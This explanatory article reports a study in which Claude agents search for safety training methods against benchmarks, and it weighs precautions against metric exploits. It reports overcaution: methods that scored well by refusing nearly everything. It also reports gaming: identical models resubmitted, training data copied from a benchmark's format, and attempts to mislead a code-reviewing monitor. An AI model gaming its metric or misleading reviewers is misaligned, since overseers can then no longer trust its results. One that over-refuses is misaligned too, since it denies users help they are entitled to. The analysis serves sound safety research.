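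The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero. They also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's score on any of three capability tests.

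The agents' weights stayed fixed, but their prompts changed as they read one another's results on a shared leaderboard, and they could build on earlier code. They also knew the metric, at least in outline, because their instructions named the benchmarks, gave the untrained model's scores and hinted at what would raise them, but included no test questions. In a test on sycophancy, removing the shared results lowered the best score from 23% to 17%, though each figure comes from a single run.

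The rules banned any use of benchmark data in training, and a separate Claude Opus 4.8 monitor read each method's code before it ran. These precautions should have stopped methods from training directly on the benchmarks.

#### Results on tests the agents never saw

For each failure, the researchers held out one benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, and audited those they chose with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the result. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

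This is good evidence that the methods changed the models' behaviour and not just their benchmark scores. But the held-out benchmarks weren't always very different from the others. For power seeking, the held-out test used other games from one of the same benchmarks.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and because taking the best of about 150 noisy scores inflates the top score.

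Selecting harder on the benchmarks brought little extra safety beyond the middle of the ranking. On deception, where a lower Petri score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, in the same order. The researchers audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell whether the gains stop or slow down.

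#### Methods that exploited their metric

Some methods did exploit their metric, most clearly when it was a single benchmark. In one run, the agents optimized for only one prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%).

Three further teams each optimized one jailbreak benchmark, and together they proposed 1,188 methods. On average, the winning methods gained almost nothing on benchmarks they weren't optimized for. An easy way to score well was to refuse everything. On HarmBench, one of the three, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusals closed 80% of the gap, while those that passed closed 29%. In the worst case, a trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

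Even with such checks, selection can favour methods that only just pass. The researchers also ran larger searches on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, using the Petri score as the metric and a check on refusals. Both winners refused slightly more than the untrained models and passed by a tiny margin. In the main runs, all ten reported methods lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If the methods had no real effect on instruction-following, the chance of all ten lowering the score would be about one in a thousand. None failed the capability check, which at that sample size can miss drops of up to 11 to 13 points. Safety training alone may have caused the drops, but the check did not stop them.

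A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, some for more than one reason. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. One lucky resubmission ranked among the top three methods for its failure, but no flagged method became a reported result. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

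### Precautions against exploits in proposed methods

Withholding the metric from the agents makes it harder for them to aim at its flaws. Chen and colleagues told their agents which benchmarks they were trying to improve on, because human researchers know this too. Withholding the names would have given only partial protection. An agent may have learned about well-known benchmarks during training, and if it submits many models and sees their scores, it can work out what the metric rewards. Withholding the scores too would stop agents from inferring the metric this way, but they could then no longer improve on their earlier attempts.

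Excluding the metric from training losses prevents methods from following its gradients. Someone has to check the code to confirm the exclusion, since a written description may leave out a step that uses the metric. The exclusion doesn't cover close substitutes, such as a second probe built from the same data or training examples in a benchmark's format. It also prevents any real improvement that training on the metric would have brought, so it may not be worthwhile when the test is weak.

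Wahi describes adding test items whose official answers are deliberately wrong, to catch methods that have used the answer key. A model that gives those answers has probably seen the key, though it could match them by coincidence. These items won't catch an exploit that works without the key.

A second test that neither the agents nor their training methods have been exposed to can reveal exploits that work only on the first. Wahi points out that new questions and new judges reveal different problems. If the same judge scores answers to new questions, the results can show that a model memorised the old questions, but not that the judge is flawed. A new judge scoring answers to the old questions can expose the first judge's flaws but not memorisation, so a second test should ideally change both.

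Even then, the two tests may share a flaw. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that humans and AI agents can miss the same systematic errors in the judgments that alignment research requires, which leaves people falsely confident that a model is aligned. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude models wrote the methods, reviewed the code, and ran and judged the Petri audits. A blind spot common to Claude models could have affected all these stages, although some benchmarks used fixed rules instead of a model as judge.

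A second test also stops being independent once people use it to select. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to pick which methods to audit, so they needed Petri as a further test. In the larger searches, Petri was the metric, so a good Petri score was not independent evidence that the winner was safe.
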